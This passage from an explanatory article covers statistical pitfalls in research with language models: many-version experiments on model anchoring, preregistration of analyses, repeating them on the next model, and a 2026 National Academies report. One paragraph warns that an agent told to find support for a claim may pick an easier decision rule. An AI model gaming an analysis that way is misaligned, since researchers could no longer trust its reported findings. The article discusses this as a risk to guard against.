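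To show how much freedom these choices leave, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that showed anchoring and presented them as independent confirmation of the effect.

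The weak point is the disclosure of earlier trials, because running an experiment privately with an AI agent costs very little and a registry can't detect it. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to repeat the analysis on the next model to be released, which nobody outside the company can try in advance. This helps, but about a quarter of the false results in their tests recurred with the next model.

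Analysts who give an analysis to an agent should write the decision rule themselves and register it with the prompt, because an agent told to find support for a claim may choose a rule that is easier to satisfy. Registering only one prompt also leaves open whether another reasonable prompt would have given a different result. Analysts can avoid both problems by registering their own rule with a small set of prompts and reporting the results from all of them.

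### What the National Academies ask of statisticians

Many of these checks are standard statistical practice applied to AI systems. In February 2026, the US National Academies published a report on the future of statistics, whose remit included the statistical work needed to use large language models responsibly. According to Zheng, who served on the committee, the report calls on statisticians to keep helping to evaluate and improve AI systems, and says it is urgent to bring statistical thinking into public education about AI.

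Most of the recommendations are for funding agencies. In *Frontiers of Statistics in Science and Engineering*, their presentation of the report, Ensor, Waller and colleagues (2026) ask federal agencies to fund more statistical work on AI, give explicit guidance on statistical rigour for AI research proposals and include reviewers with statistical expertise. The case for expert reviewers doesn't depend on who makes it, though the call for more statistics funding is unsurprising from a committee made up largely of statisticians.

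According to the presentation, a workforce that understands AI should be able to evaluate a model's output, recognise possible biases and take uncertainty into account when making decisions. The presentation also lists version control for models and audit trails for shared research infrastructure. These would make the checks above much easier, because analysts need an agent's exact version to replay it and a record of the analyses it tried to count them.
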